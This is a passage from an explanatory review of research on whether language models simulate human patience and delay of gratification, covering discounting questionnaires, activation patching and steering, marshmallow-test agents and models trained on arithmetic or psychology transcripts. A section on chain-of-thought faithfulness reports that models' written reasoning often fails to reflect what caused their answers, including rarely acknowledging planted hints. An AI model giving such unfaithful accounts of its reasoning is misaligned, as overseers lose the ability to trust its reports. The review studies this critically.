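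Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tested offers beyond the 27 published ones. For each item they kept today's sum and the delay, and varied the later sum until the model's answer changed, halving the range at each step and going up to 20 times today's sum. The median k for Qwen3-4B was 0.018 as the ordinary adult and 0.033 as the heroin user, quite close to the human 0.013 and 0.025. A researcher who saw only these medians could have concluded that the simulation worked. But the same model had scored 0.0025 and 0.0041 on the questionnaire, and individual items implied values of k as high as 0.657 for the ordinary adult. For Qwen3-8B, the heroin-user persona lowered the median from 0.057 to 0.002, the opposite of the human pattern.

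The search method may have added to the confusion. Halving the range finds only one point at which the answer changes, so if a model switches back and forth as the sum rises, that point depends on which sums the search tried. When Qwen3-8B answered as an ordinary adult, the search found a switching point on only eight of 27 items. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret a missing switching point as extreme impatience, and in some cases they are clearly right. When Qwen3-4B had to explain its choice first, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. But in another example, Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. Some of the missing points may therefore come from a model that always chooses to wait.

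Asking for an explanation also changed how Qwen3-8B responded as the heroin persona. It chose the delayed money on 22 of the 27 original items, and its explanations were about recovery and self-control. Text about addiction has at least two themes, craving and recovery, and the same persona could apparently lead the model to either.

### A deadline that makes one answer correct

Choices about waiting usually have no correct answer, but they can have one when there is a deadline. In another experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most prompts also told the model to choose the option with the greatest benefit for a stated time horizon. If the horizon is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so it is the correct choice however patient the chooser is. The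 researchers varied the horizon, the reward, the order and labels of the options and the framing of the task, giving 960 prompts per model.

At those three horizons, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose the $20,000 almost every time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the small Qwen model, did so only half the time, because it mostly took whichever option was listed first. With a two-year horizon, its answer changed every time the researchers swapped the order of the options.

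Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models pass by following a crude rule, choosing the short-term option for any horizon under ten years. Their evidence is that the models' answers switch from one option to the other at exactly ten years. But correct reasoning would produce the same switch, because the larger sum always arrived after ten years. If it arrived after four years instead, a model that compares dates would choose it for a five-year horizon, while a model following the ten-year rule would still take the $20,000. Their better evidence is that the smaller Claude models became sensitive to the order of the options at horizons of 20 and 50 years, when both sums arrive in time.

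The prompts without a horizon also measure patience, and the order of the options matters here too. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year option 100 percent of the time when it came second and 23 percent when it came first, for an average of 62 percent. Order affected Claude Opus 4.7 much less. It was also very patient, choosing $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months 81 percent of the time. Someone with a k of 0.013 would prefer the $20,000, valuing it at about $5,930 today and the $100,000 at about $2,060, although this calculation extends Kirby's rate far beyond the delays in the questionnaire.

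### Where the model computes the choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues examined the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to find out where the choice arises. The model processes a prompt in 36 successive layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts that lead to different choices, then repeat one run with some activations copied in from the other. If the choice changes, the copied activations carried information that affected it.

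One pair of prompts differed only in a sentence that set a horizon of eight months. The model chose $20,000 in six months with the sentence and $500,000 in ten years without it. Copying the main stream of activations from one run into the other restored about a tenth of the difference between them at layer 20 and nearly all of it at layer 24. Other pairs and methods also pointed to the upper half of the model. A layer 24 component that moves information between parts of the text ranked at or near the top in all four methods that compared components.

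The activations also show when the model settles on an answer. They contain information about the time horizon while the model is still reading the prompt, but the two choices become clearly distinguishable only over the few markers that end the user's turn and open the model's turn, before the model writes anything.

Researchers can also push the model's choice in one direction, a technique called steering. They average the activations for long-term answers, subtract the average for short-term ones, and add the result to the activations while the model runs. At layer 22, this multiplied the relative odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4. Steering worked less well at layer 26, even though a simple classifier could use the activations there to tell long-term from short-term answers 99.2 percent of the time, so information that is easy to read at a layer does not necessarily drive the choice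 there.

In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) tested steering by having Qwen3-32B advise a user on 768 choices between an immediate sum and a later one, with delays from one hour to ten years. They took the steering direction from questions about planning, such as whether a roadmap should consider the next 30 days or the next ten years. Without steering, the model recommended waiting only when the later sum was at least 2.67 times the immediate one, averaged over all delays. Strong steering toward the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and equally strong steering toward the long term lowered it to 1.12. Steering in random directions at the same strength had smaller effects, which didn't consistently raise or lower the ratio.

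A direction learned from talk about roadmaps can change advice about dollars, so the advice isn't a fixed reply to a familiar question. Mráz and Shenk caution that the direction may also contain urgency or abstraction, and the strongest steering they applied was large, at 36 to 63 percent of the size of the activations it was added to. Steering is also weak evidence of where a choice normally comes from, because a remembered impression that people are impatient could pass through the same layers as a calculation, and steering would shift both.

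The patching experiments are similarly limited, because they used an investment task with no simulated person and included only ten pairs in which neither prompt had a time horizon. A more direct test of simulation would copy activations between a prompt about a heroin user and one about an ordinary adult. If the same upper layers carried the difference, the persona would be changing how the model weighs time. If swapping the activations at the word "heroin" was enough to produce the difference, and the amounts of money hardly mattered, the difference would more likely come from a stereotype.

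### Why the studies disagree about the gap

Two studies (Goli and Singh; Ross and colleagues) found models less patient than people, while two others (Erdem and Ashok; Rios-Sialer and colleagues) found them more patient. One obvious explanation is that the second two tested newer models, but the studies also used different questions, roles and groups of people. The table converts four of the results to a common measure, the value today of $100 due in a year.

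| Study | Model's role | Value to models | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh, GPT-4 in dollars | Survey participant | $46 | $77 to $96 |
| Erdem and Ashok, seven models | Itself | $91 to $100 | About $50 |
| Fish and colleagues, 16 models | Choosing for a user | $89 to $96 | No comparison |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, questionnaire | Ordinary adult | $52 to $63 | $17 |

The figures for people vary more than the figures for models. GPT-4's 2023 figure of $46 looks impatient against Goli and Singh's benchmark, but would look patient against the $17 implied by Kirby's questionnaire. The $17 is an extrapolation, since the questionnaire covers shorter delays, but people's measured discount rates do depend on the task. People tend to discount small sums more steeply than large ones, and Kirby's sums are small. The disagreement about whether models are more or less patient than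 people therefore comes partly from comparing models with different people, who answered different questions.

GPT-4's implied discount rate was about 119 percent in 2023, whereas Fish and colleagues found rates of 6.7 percent for GPT-4o and 4.9 percent for GPT-5. A drop that large probably reflects a real change in the models, but their roles also differed. GPT-4 was playing a survey participant, while the later models were choosing for a user. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4's attitude to gambles differed between playing a teenager or a pensioner and advising one. Attitudes to waiting may well differ between roles too, but none of these studies gave one model the same money offers in both.

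Very small stakes cause a separate problem. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) offered a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week that fell from 20 cents to 13. Someone with a k of 0.013 should switch to waiting when the earlier sum falls below about 16 cents. But a real person might take the 16 cents because four more aren't worth the trouble of remembering. A model that took the earlier money for that reason would simulate people well, but the discount rate calculated from its choices would be misleading.

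### What the distance from human figures implies

Most of these studies did not ask the model to simulate a person. When GPT-5 chooses for a user as though money earns about 5 percent a year, it is giving sensible financial advice. Someone with a k of 0.013 would reject every offer in Fish and colleagues' grid, because they would want $139 for even the shortest wait and the largest offer is $105. An assistant that turned down $105 next month on a user's behalf would be choosing more as people do, but it would be less useful to the user. Only Goli and Singh's study, which asked models to answer as survey participants, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues' study, which gave them personas, clearly tested whether a model can answer as someone else would.

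The Kirby results are the better test of recall, because the 27 items and the average scores are both published and the heroin persona closely follows the original patients. A model would score about 0.013 as the ordinary adult and 0.025 as the heroin user whether it recalled the published results or faithfully simulated the two groups. Qwen3-4B's scores were too low by factors of about five and six. This is equally good evidence against simple recall and faithful simulation, so it doesn't help to decide between them.

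General knowledge, with some help from scripts, fits the answers better. Models have a concept of interest, and they associate heroin with impulsiveness or with recovery. The smaller ones also have biases unrelated to time, such as choosing the first option. Kirby's findings may still have been in their training data. A model might be able to state that heroin users discount about twice as steeply as other people, yet fail to apply that fact when simulating a heroin user.

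If a future model scored 0.013 on the questionnaire, recall would again be a plausible explanation. The researcher could then ask the same simulated adult how much money in 30 days would be as good as $100 today. The answer should be about $139, which follows from the published rate but probably appears in no paper about the questionnaire.

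## What happens when the waiting task is played out step by step?

A child in the marshmallow test can give up at any moment, but GPT-4's Janice made her choice only once. Olga Manakina, Igor Bogdanov and Chung-Horng Lung, of Carleton University in Canada, posted two studies in 2026 in which a simulated participant has to keep waiting. The first, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, used one model, and the second, by Bogdanov and colleagues, used eight.

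Each participant is an agent, meaning a language model that software prompts again after each action. The agent starts with one marshmallow, can eat it at any time, and is promised two marshmallows if it waits 20 minutes. The software simulates the wait by telling the agent that another minute has passed and asking what it will do. The agent writes a thought, may ask itself a few questions, and must then answer with exactly "I eat the marshmallow" or "I wait". The run ends if the agent eats the marshmallow.

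The researchers varied the agent's age (child, adult, senior or unstated) and its appetite for sweets (craving, liking, neutral or unstated). They also varied whether it was required or only allowed to question itself, and whether it saw what other agents had done, which made 64 combinations. They never changed the rewards or the length of the wait.

### Survival and hazard

A survival curve gives the share of participants still waiting after each step. The hazard at a step is the share of those still waiting who give in at that step. Suppose 100 agents start and the task has three steps.

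| Step | Still waiting before | Eat at this step | Hazard | Still waiting after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 10% | 72 |
| 3 | 72 | 18 | 25% | 54 |

Fewer agents ate at step 3 than at step 1, but the hazard was higher because only 72 were still waiting. The final survival rate is the product of the shares that waited at each step, 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.54. A researcher who knew only that 46 agents ate could not tell whether the temptation was strongest at the start or near the end.

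Both studies compare conditions by the odds of eating at a given minute, which equal the hazard divided by one minus the hazard. A hazard of 20 percent gives odds of 0.25.

### Who ate

The first study ran 19,200 agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and 75.9 percent of them waited to the end. Another 12.5 percent ate at the first opportunity, about half of all who ate. After that, on average, less than 1 percent of the remaining agents ate each minute.

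Whether an agent waited depended mostly on its persona. Manakina and colleagues estimate that the odds of eating at any given minute were 66.3 times as high for a child as for an adult. If an adult had a 0.1 percent chance of eating each minute, a child would have about a 6.2 percent chance, and after 20 minutes about 2 percent of the adults and 72 percent of the children would have eaten, a ratio well below 66. Seniors had 7.6 times the adult's odds. An agent with a neutral attitude to sweets had 0.03 times the odds of one that craved them. When the researchers left out both the age and the craving, the share who waited approached 100 percent.

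The second study covered 84,540 runs on eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and the same Gemini model. Most are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Bogdanov and colleagues report that 17.6 percent of the agents ate. They count 14,025 agents that ate, which is 16.6 percent of the runs, so the 17.6 percent is probably an average across the conditions. The child persona again raised the odds of eating, by a factor of 8.65, and the senior persona raised them by a factor of 5.6.

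The larger study seems to contain the smaller one, with seven models added, so the two results are probably not independent. Both papers report exactly 15 invalid runs. In the first, 4,619 Gemini agents ate. The second classifies the reasons of 4,545 Gemini agents who ate, after setting aside some that fitted no category.

### What the persona effect says about recall

Each of the eight models was almost certainly trained on descriptions of the marshmallow test, and the rules of the task make it easy to recognize. Yet nearly all agents with no persona waited, whereas most children in the original studies gave in when the treats were in view. If the models did recognize the test, that was not enough to make them reproduce the published result. The models also differed widely from one another. GPT-4o-mini produced 15 of the classified reasons for eating and Gemini produced 4,545, although accounts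 of the test were available to both.

This evidence doesn't rule out a more selective kind of recall. The published participants were children, so a model might recall that children eat the marshmallow and apply this only when it plays a child. The results for seniors count somewhat against that, since the well-known experiments included no 75-year-olds. A stereotype explains the whole pattern more simply. Small children are impulsive in almost any text that mentions them, and telling an agent that it craves sweets comes close to telling it to eat one. It is also unclear why agents without a persona wait. Their choice could come from the popular moral that waiting is the right thing to do, or from the observation that two marshmallows are more than one and that a program loses nothing by waiting.

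Neither study settles whether the models reason or recall, because neither disguised the task or varied the offer. An agent has to write the word "marshmallow" to eat, and some of the child's impatience may come from that word, since Bose found with conformity that naming an experiment can be enough to produce its textbook effect. Because the offer never changed, we can't tell whether these agents would have waited less for a smaller reward or a longer delay. Both studies also used a single "child" category, so they don't test whether younger children give in sooner, as the younger versions of GPT-4's Janice did.

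### When agents and children give in

The timing of the eating can also be compared with data from people. In 2018, Watts and colleagues reexamined the link between waiting and later success, using data on 918 American children aged about four and a half. Each child sat in view of a favorite treat and could ring a bell to end the wait, which lasted at most seven minutes. The researchers divided the children by whether their mothers had finished college.

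| Mother's education | Gave in within 20 seconds | 20 seconds to 2 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes | Waited all 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No college degree (552 children) | 23% | 16% | 16% | 45% |
| College degree (366 children) | 10% | 10% | 12% | 68% |

In the first group, the hazard works out at about 13 percent a minute between 20 seconds and two minutes, and about 6 percent a minute after that. The second group's hazard also fell, from about 7 percent a minute to about 3. So the children and the Gemini agents both gave in quickly at first and more slowly later, but the agents' later hazard was several times lower than the children's. The comparison is rough because the agents' figures pool children with adults and seniors, and the papers show the child persona's curve only as a plot.

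An early burst of eating is weak evidence that a model is copying children, because discounting predicts one too. Under the hyperbolic formula, two marshmallows in 20 minutes are better than one now if the discount rate k is below 1/20 per minute. With three minutes left, waiting is better if k is below 1/3. Anyone who chooses to wait at the start should therefore keep waiting, so all the eating should happen at the first step. The exponential and quasi-hyperbolic formulas give the same prediction.

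In one of the sample runs that Bogdanov and colleagues print, GPT-4o-mini plays an adult who is neutral about sweets, waits for 17 minutes and then eats three minutes before the end. No single discount rate can explain this. *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* describes how people can have a good reason to give up after waiting for a while. Someone who doesn't know when a wait will end may come to expect a longer remaining delay the longer it has already lasted, as with a bus that is so late that it may have been canceled. This reason could apply to the children in Mischel and Ebbesen's experiment, who hadn't been told when the experimenter would return, but not to the agents, because the software counted the minutes for them.

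Chance could explain some of the late eating. An agent with a 1 percent probability of eating at each step has about an 18 percent probability of eating somewhere in 20 steps, even if nothing about its situation changes. Familiarity with stories in which willpower runs out could also explain some of it. Bogdanov and colleagues found that the hazard rose a second time after minute 14 for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral's open model Devstral Small. A constant probability of eating would not produce that second rise.

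### Seeing what other agents do

The two studies appear to disagree about whether seeing other agents affects waiting. In the study that used only Gemini, agents that could not see the others had 0.78 times the odds of eating at a given minute. This effect was statistically clear but made little practical difference, as 76.3 percent of these agents waited to the end, compared with 75.4 percent of those that could see the others. Across the eight models in the other study, the odds ratio was 0.99, indistinguishable from no effect, and slightly more agents waited when they could see the others (82.7 percent) than when they could not (82.2 percent).

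If the larger study contains the Gemini runs, both results can be right. In that case, the other seven models together must have leaned slightly the opposite way, and the effect Manakina and colleagues found is specific to one model.

An average effect near zero could also hide two opposing effects. An agent might be more likely to eat after seeing others eat, and more likely to wait after seeing them wait. Most agents wait, so an agent mostly sees others waiting. The first study's hazard model includes only whether an agent could see the others, not what they did. In *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*, which tested real children, a partner's promise to wait helped only the younger ones.

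### The reasons agents wrote

Each agent writes a thought before it answers, so the runs also contain reasons. Bogdanov and colleagues collected the last thought of every agent that ate. They read 100 of these to draw up seven categories, then had Gemini 3.0 Flash sort all 14,025. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the model's labels and mostly agreed with them (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The categories cover 13,780 of the 14,025 thoughts.

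| Category | What the agent writes about | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse or craving | Wanting the marshmallow now | 37.4% |
| Cost and benefit | Whether the second marshmallow is worth the wait | 34.4% |
| Self-control and rules | What it should do or is allowed to do | 12.8% |
| Fatigue | Being tired or bored after so long | 10.6% |
| Social influence | What the others are doing | 2.5% |
| Confusion about the rules | A mistaken idea of the task | 1.6% |
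| Special opportunity | Why this moment is an exception | 0.8% |

The mix of reasons changes over the 20 minutes. In the first six steps, impulse accounts for 42.6 percent of the reasons. In the last six, it falls to 16 percent, while cost and benefit reaches 42.4 percent and fatigue reaches 19.7 percent.

That looks like a person whose craving fades and whose patience wears out. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models have most likely learned how people write about self-control. They don't believe the models tire, and they add that the task itself gives an agent more elapsed time to complain about as it goes on. A third explanation is that the agents still waiting at minute 14 are not a fair sample of those who started. Child personas gave impulse as their reason 53.8 percent of the time and cost and benefit 11.6 percent, whereas seniors gave cost and benefit 63.8 percent of the time. If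 the impulsive child personas eat first, the later reasons will sound more calculating even though no agent has started to reason differently. The models also differ in this way, as Gemini's agents tended to eat early and write about impulse. Comparing early and late reasons within one persona and one model would remove this problem.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report that, among agents that ate, thoughts with more reasoning were more often self-contradictory. They measured reasoning by counting words such as "because", "if" and "but" per 100 words, and called a thought contradictory if it contained both a statement in favor of waiting and one in favor of eating. The share of contradictory thoughts was 0.43 percent in the quarter with the fewest such words, 1.54 and 1.15 percent in the next two quarters, and 1.89 percent in the quarter with the most.

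The increase is about fourfold, but only from roughly 15 thoughts to 65, out of some 3,450 in each quarter. The correlation is 0.04, close to zero, and is statistically significant only because the sample is so large. The result is also partly built into the measure. In "it would be better to wait, but I'll eat it now", the word "but" is one of the counted words, and it joins the two statements that make the thought contradictory. Many people would call that sentence an honest account of weakness, and it is poor evidence that careful reasoning makes an agent less consistent.

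A more serious limitation is that the analysis leaves out the agents that kept waiting. If they wrote about craving just as often, then mentions of craving don't distinguish the agents that ate from those that waited.

### Do the reasons show what moved the answer?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can be persuasive without being faithful. Researchers often test for faithfulness by planting a hint in a question. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained to reason acknowledged relying on such a hint less than 20 percent of the time.

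The marshmallow agents write a thought before they choose, so the thought can affect the choice. Janice's explanation, which GPT-4 wrote after her choice, could not. The settings in the eight-model study make such an effect likely for the marshmallow agents. At each point the software kept only the most probable words that together held 70 percent of the probability. If "wait" alone held 70 percent, the agent could not eat. So when agents with identical prompts nearly all wait and a few eat, the few must usually have written something first that made eating much more probable.

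But a written thought can change the agent's answer without mentioning what prompted the thought. An agent might write that it has considered the matter and one marshmallow is enough, when the word "child" in its prompt led it to write that. The thoughts may also affect the answer less here than in harder tasks, because choosing between "wait" and "eat" takes no working out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, and that models often keep writing after they have settled on one.

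An agent's stated reasoning may be least reliable when the decision is close. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that the final step from reasoning to answer was less faithful when models were more uncertain about their answers. This held in every model and dataset tested, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. If this carries over to the marshmallow task, the reasoning of an agent that hesitates and finally eats is a poor guide to why it ate.

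A researcher can check a reason by changing the thing it mentions and running the prompt again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that does this. In one case, the open model Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a short computer function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and when the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 answers, which is good evidence that the names caused it. Karvonen and colleagues also ran the system on models that reason before answering, and found many behaviors whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible reasoning. Tools that read a model's internal activations did not improve predictions made from the transcript.

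The marshmallow studies already contain some experiments of this kind. Craving passes, because agents ate far less when the researchers removed it from the persona. Social influence does not clearly pass, because company changed the reasons agents gave much more than it changed their behavior. Agents in company cited social influence as their reason for eating 5 percent of the time and isolated agents never did, yet the two groups ate about equally often across the eight models. Agents in company also cited fatigue less often than isolated agents did (7.7 percent against 13.4 percent).

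Requiring agents to question themselves had a similar result, in that they sounded more deliberate but were not more patient. Compared with agents for which self-questioning was optional, they gave slightly more cost-and-benefit reasons (36.1 percent, against 32.6 percent) and fewer impulsive ones, but their odds of eating were 1.1 times as high, and 1.42 times as high with Gemini alone.

Even a stated reason that accurately reflects how the model chose might differ from a person's reason. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026), models simulated consumers reading about a new product, and their reasons predicted people's reactions worse than the reasons people gave. One person doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect well enough, while a simulated consumer may list the same ingredients as an attraction because the product description presents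 them that way. A child persona that explains its choice by a craving named in the prompt may also be taking its reason from the text it was given.

Nobody has yet tested whether fatigue affects the agents' choices. A researcher could start a new agent at minute 16, with no record of earlier answers, and compare it with one that has already written "I wait" 16 times. If both eat equally often, the choice depends on the announced time rather than the experience of waiting. Repeating the comparison with rides on a garden railway instead of food would also disguise the task, which neither study did.

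## What do models with known training data show?

OpenAI and Google have not published the text that trained GPT-4 and Gemini, so outside researchers can only infer from a model's answers whether it is recalling an experiment. When researchers know everything a model was trained on, they can rule out recall of any experiment that is not in that text. They can also train the same model again on different text to see which parts of the text its human-like behavior depends on, which they cannot learn by changing only the prompt.

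Two models allow this kind of test, one fully and the other partly. The first was trained only on arithmetic equations that its developers generated. The second, Centaur, is Llama 3.1 further trained on public transcripts of psychology experiments, but Meta has not released Llama 3.1's original training text.

### A million equations

In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a language model called Arithmetic-GPT from scratch. It has about 10 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 70 billion in the version of Llama behind Centaur. Its vocabulary consists of 320 symbols, which are numbers, arithmetic operators and a few special marks. Because the vocabulary contains no words, the model could not have been trained on descriptions of the marshmallow test or any other experiment.

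The training text was one million equations. One example is 0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 10 = 7.2, which gives the present value of $1 in one year and $10 in two years for someone who discounts money exponentially, by 20 percent for each year of delay. Others multiply amounts by probabilities, as one would to find the average value of a gamble. A perfectly rational person would have to do such calculations to choose between delayed or uncertain rewards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people's departures from rational choice could come largely from errors in these calculations.

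The researchers also chose how often each number appeared. In the version they call ecological, probabilities followed a Beta(0.27, 0.27) distribution, in which values near 0 and 1 are common and values near 0.5 are rare. Earlier research had found that this distribution matches how often people use English phrases for different probabilities. Amounts of money followed a power law with an exponent of −0.945, based on payments out of British bank accounts, so an amount near 10 appeared about nine times as often as one near 100. In a second version, all probabilities from 0 to 1 and all amounts from 0 to 300 were equally likely.

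### From equations to human choices

Arithmetic-GPT can complete equations but cannot choose between offers directly. To predict human choices with it, Zhu and colleagues rewrote each offer as a calculation with a fixed discount factor. At their daily factor of 0.99, the bicycle seller's $60 in ten days becomes 0.99¹⁰ × 60, or about $54, while $50 today stays at $50.

The researchers gave the model these calculations and recorded its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input inside the model. They took one embedding for each option and one for the difference between the two, 960 numbers per choice in total. They then used logistic regression, a formula that weights and combines these numbers, to predict what share of people would choose each option. They fitted the weights to real people's choices.

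Zhu and colleagues used two datasets on intertemporal choice, one with 221 participants and the other with 12,906. The table shows the percentage of the variation in people's choices that each method explained. "Fitted" means the researchers tested a method on the same choices they had fitted it to. "Held out" means they fitted it to 90 percent of the choices and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. The held-out figures are more trustworthy, because a regression with 960 weights can fit chance patterns.

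| Method | 221 people, fitted | 221 people, held out | 12,906 people, fitted | 12,906 people, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, ecological numbers | 67.8 | 57.1 | 95.5 | 83.7 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform numbers | 64.0 | 56.7 | 96.1 | 81.5 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, ecological numbers, answers corrupted | 60.7 | 55.3 | 80.1 | 68.3 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 10.8 | 15.3 | 21.1 | 50.4 |
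| Llama 3 70B, embeddings of the offers in words | 66.5 | 52.7 | 98.0 | 89.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, asked to choose | 4.0 | – | 3.0 | – |
| Neural network trained on human choices | 60.6 | 58.7 | 94.0 | 84.9 |
| Hyperbolic formula | 53.4 | – | 36.1 | – |

Arithmetic-GPT's embeddings predicted held-out human choices about as well as a neural network trained directly on human choices. They also explained the choices better than the hyperbolic formula did, by a wide margin in the larger data set. That comparison favors the arithmetic model, though, because the regression on its embeddings has hundreds of adjustable parameters and the hyperbolic formula has very few.

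The controls show how much of this success came from learning arithmetic. An untrained copy of the model, with random parameters, still explained 50.4 percent of the variation in the larger data set. Even a random network turns different offers into different numbers, and the regression can find useful patterns in them. Training on equations with corrupted answers raised the figure to 68.3 percent, and training on correct ones raised it to 83.7. In the smaller data set, training made a large difference, but correct answers gave about the same result as corrupted ones (57.1 percent against 55.3, a difference within the margin of error).

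Using ecological numbers made little difference to these predictions. It improved the held-out result by 0.4 percentage points in the smaller data set and 2.2 in the larger one, where a steeper power law with an exponent of −2 did better still, at 85.9 percent. Training on 10,000 equations worked as well as training on a million.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for a discount curve inside the model. They gave it the discount factors for delays of 0 to 30 days and reduced its embeddings to one dimension. The factors shrink exponentially, but the embeddings roughly followed a hyperbola. This shape is interesting because no human data went into it. The hyperbola's k was 0.08, within the range of 0.01 to 0.1 that the paper gives as typical of people, but this match is less interesting because the researchers had rescaled the curve to run from 0 to 1, which affects the best-fitting k.

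Zhu and colleagues also treat discount factors of 0.85 a year, 0.98 a month and 0.99 a day as equivalent, but 0.99 a day compounds to about 0.03 a year. The mismatch probably comes from truncating the factors to two decimal places. The model therefore received very different calculations for the same delay depending on whether it was expressed in days or years. The regression may have partly compensated for this, but it is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the k of 0.08.

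### What the arithmetic model can and cannot tell us about simulation

Arithmetic-GPT shows that a model trained on no psychology can still contain information useful for predicting human choices about waiting. A successful prediction is therefore not enough to show that a model is recalling an experiment. But the equations Arithmetic-GPT was trained on could not have supplied the information about how patient people are. That came from the regression, which Zhu and colleagues fitted to thousands of human choices.

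When the researchers told Llama 3 that it was taking part in an intertemporal choice experiment and asked it to choose, the probabilities it gave to the two options explained only 3 or 4 percent of the variation in people's choices. A regression fitted to its embeddings of the same kind of offers explained 52.7 and 89.9 percent on held-out data. The model contained information that could predict people's choices, but it did not use that information to answer as people do.

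A researcher who asks GPT-4 to play Janice has only its answers, with no regression to correct them, so the arithmetic result gives little reason to trust simulated participants. We also can't infer from it where GPT-4's answers came from, because GPT-4 may have reproduced material that wasn't in Arithmetic-GPT's training data.

### How Centaur learned from 160 experiments

In *Centaur* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues trained the language model itself, also called Centaur, on human choices. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into ordinary text to make Psych-101, a collection of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript gives the instructions, then records what one person saw and chose throughout the session, along with any feedback they received.

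They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices in these transcripts. They left the model's original parameters unchanged and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. They used data from 90 percent of the participants in each experiment for training and the rest for testing.

They measure success by the negative log-likelihood. For each choice, they take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did and reverse the sign, then average the results. Lower scores are better, and 0.69 is the score for giving two options equal probability. Centaur averaged 0.44 on the held-out participants, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for a collection of cognitive models, which are formulas psychologists designed for particular tasks.

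Centaur was trained on Psych-101, which includes an intertemporal choice experiment. On held-out participants in that experiment, Centaur scored 0.434, Llama 0.734 and the hyperbolic formula 0.659, where lower is better. Llama did worse than guessing, and the formula did only slightly better than guessing. Centaur predicted these choices well, but its score is not evidence that it could predict choices about waiting if it had never seen any.

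The hyperbolic formula was also at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues fitted a single discount rate to everyone in the training data, while Centaur's input included each participant's earlier choices. Those choices help predict the next one, since someone who has just turned down several offers to wait will probably turn down another.

Binz and colleagues' own analysis suggests that this made a large difference. For the intertemporal experiment and one on gambles, they estimated a noise ceiling, the best score a model could reach given the randomness in people's choices. With the earlier choices in the prompt, Centaur scored above this ceiling, which is possible because the usual estimate ignores patterns across a person's choices. Without them, Centaur only matched the cognitive models, at roughly half the estimated ceiling.

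Binz and colleagues also checked whether Llama had memorized the experiments. Memorized text becomes very easy for a model to predict after the first few words, so they looked for that sudden improvement. They found no sign of memorization in any experiment. But they had written the transcripts themselves, so the exact wording was unlikely to be in Llama's training text. The check would not detect a model that had learned an experiment's published result from text with different wording.

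### Changed stories, changed structures and new domains

Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. They changed the surface details of a familiar task, then its structure, and finally used a type of task that Centaur had not been trained on.

The first test used the two-step task, in which a participant makes two choices in a row and learns from the rewards. The transcripts of this task in Psych-101 describe spaceships traveling to planets in search of treasure, but the test used data from people who had done the task with a story about magic carpets. The second test changed the structure of a different task, adding a third option to an experiment on learning which of two options gives more reward. The third test used a new type of task, logical reasoning, with questions based on the American law school admission test.

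| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama in all three tests, and it also did well in six other types of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. Its advantage over Llama must come from its additional training, which included no experiments with magic carpets. The advantage therefore cannot come from recalling the carpet results, and Centaur must have learned something that carries over to new stories.

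The changes were not equally demanding. Psych-101 had no other experiments with exactly three options, but it had some with more than three, so a third option may not have been very unfamiliar. The improvement on logical reasoning was real but small, with the typical probability Centaur gave to a person's actual answer rising from about 15 to 19 percent. In these sequential tasks, Centaur was also given participants' earlier choices. If people tend to repeat a choice that has just been rewarded, for example, a model could use that pattern to predict choices equally well in stories about spaceships and carpets.

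Centaur succeeded with new cover stories, but not with every kind of rewording. It did hardly better than Llama on the moral scenarios that Schröder and colleagues reworded.

### Predicting without the instructions

Earlier choices can make a prediction surprisingly good even when the predictor knows nothing about the task. Suppose that participants in a waiting experiment repeat their previous choice 80 percent of the time. A program that gives the previous choice a probability of 0.8, without reading the amounts or delays, has this average score:

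−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50

That would easily beat the hyperbolic formula's score of 0.659 on Psych-101. But the program would make the same prediction whether the larger reward came in two days or two years.

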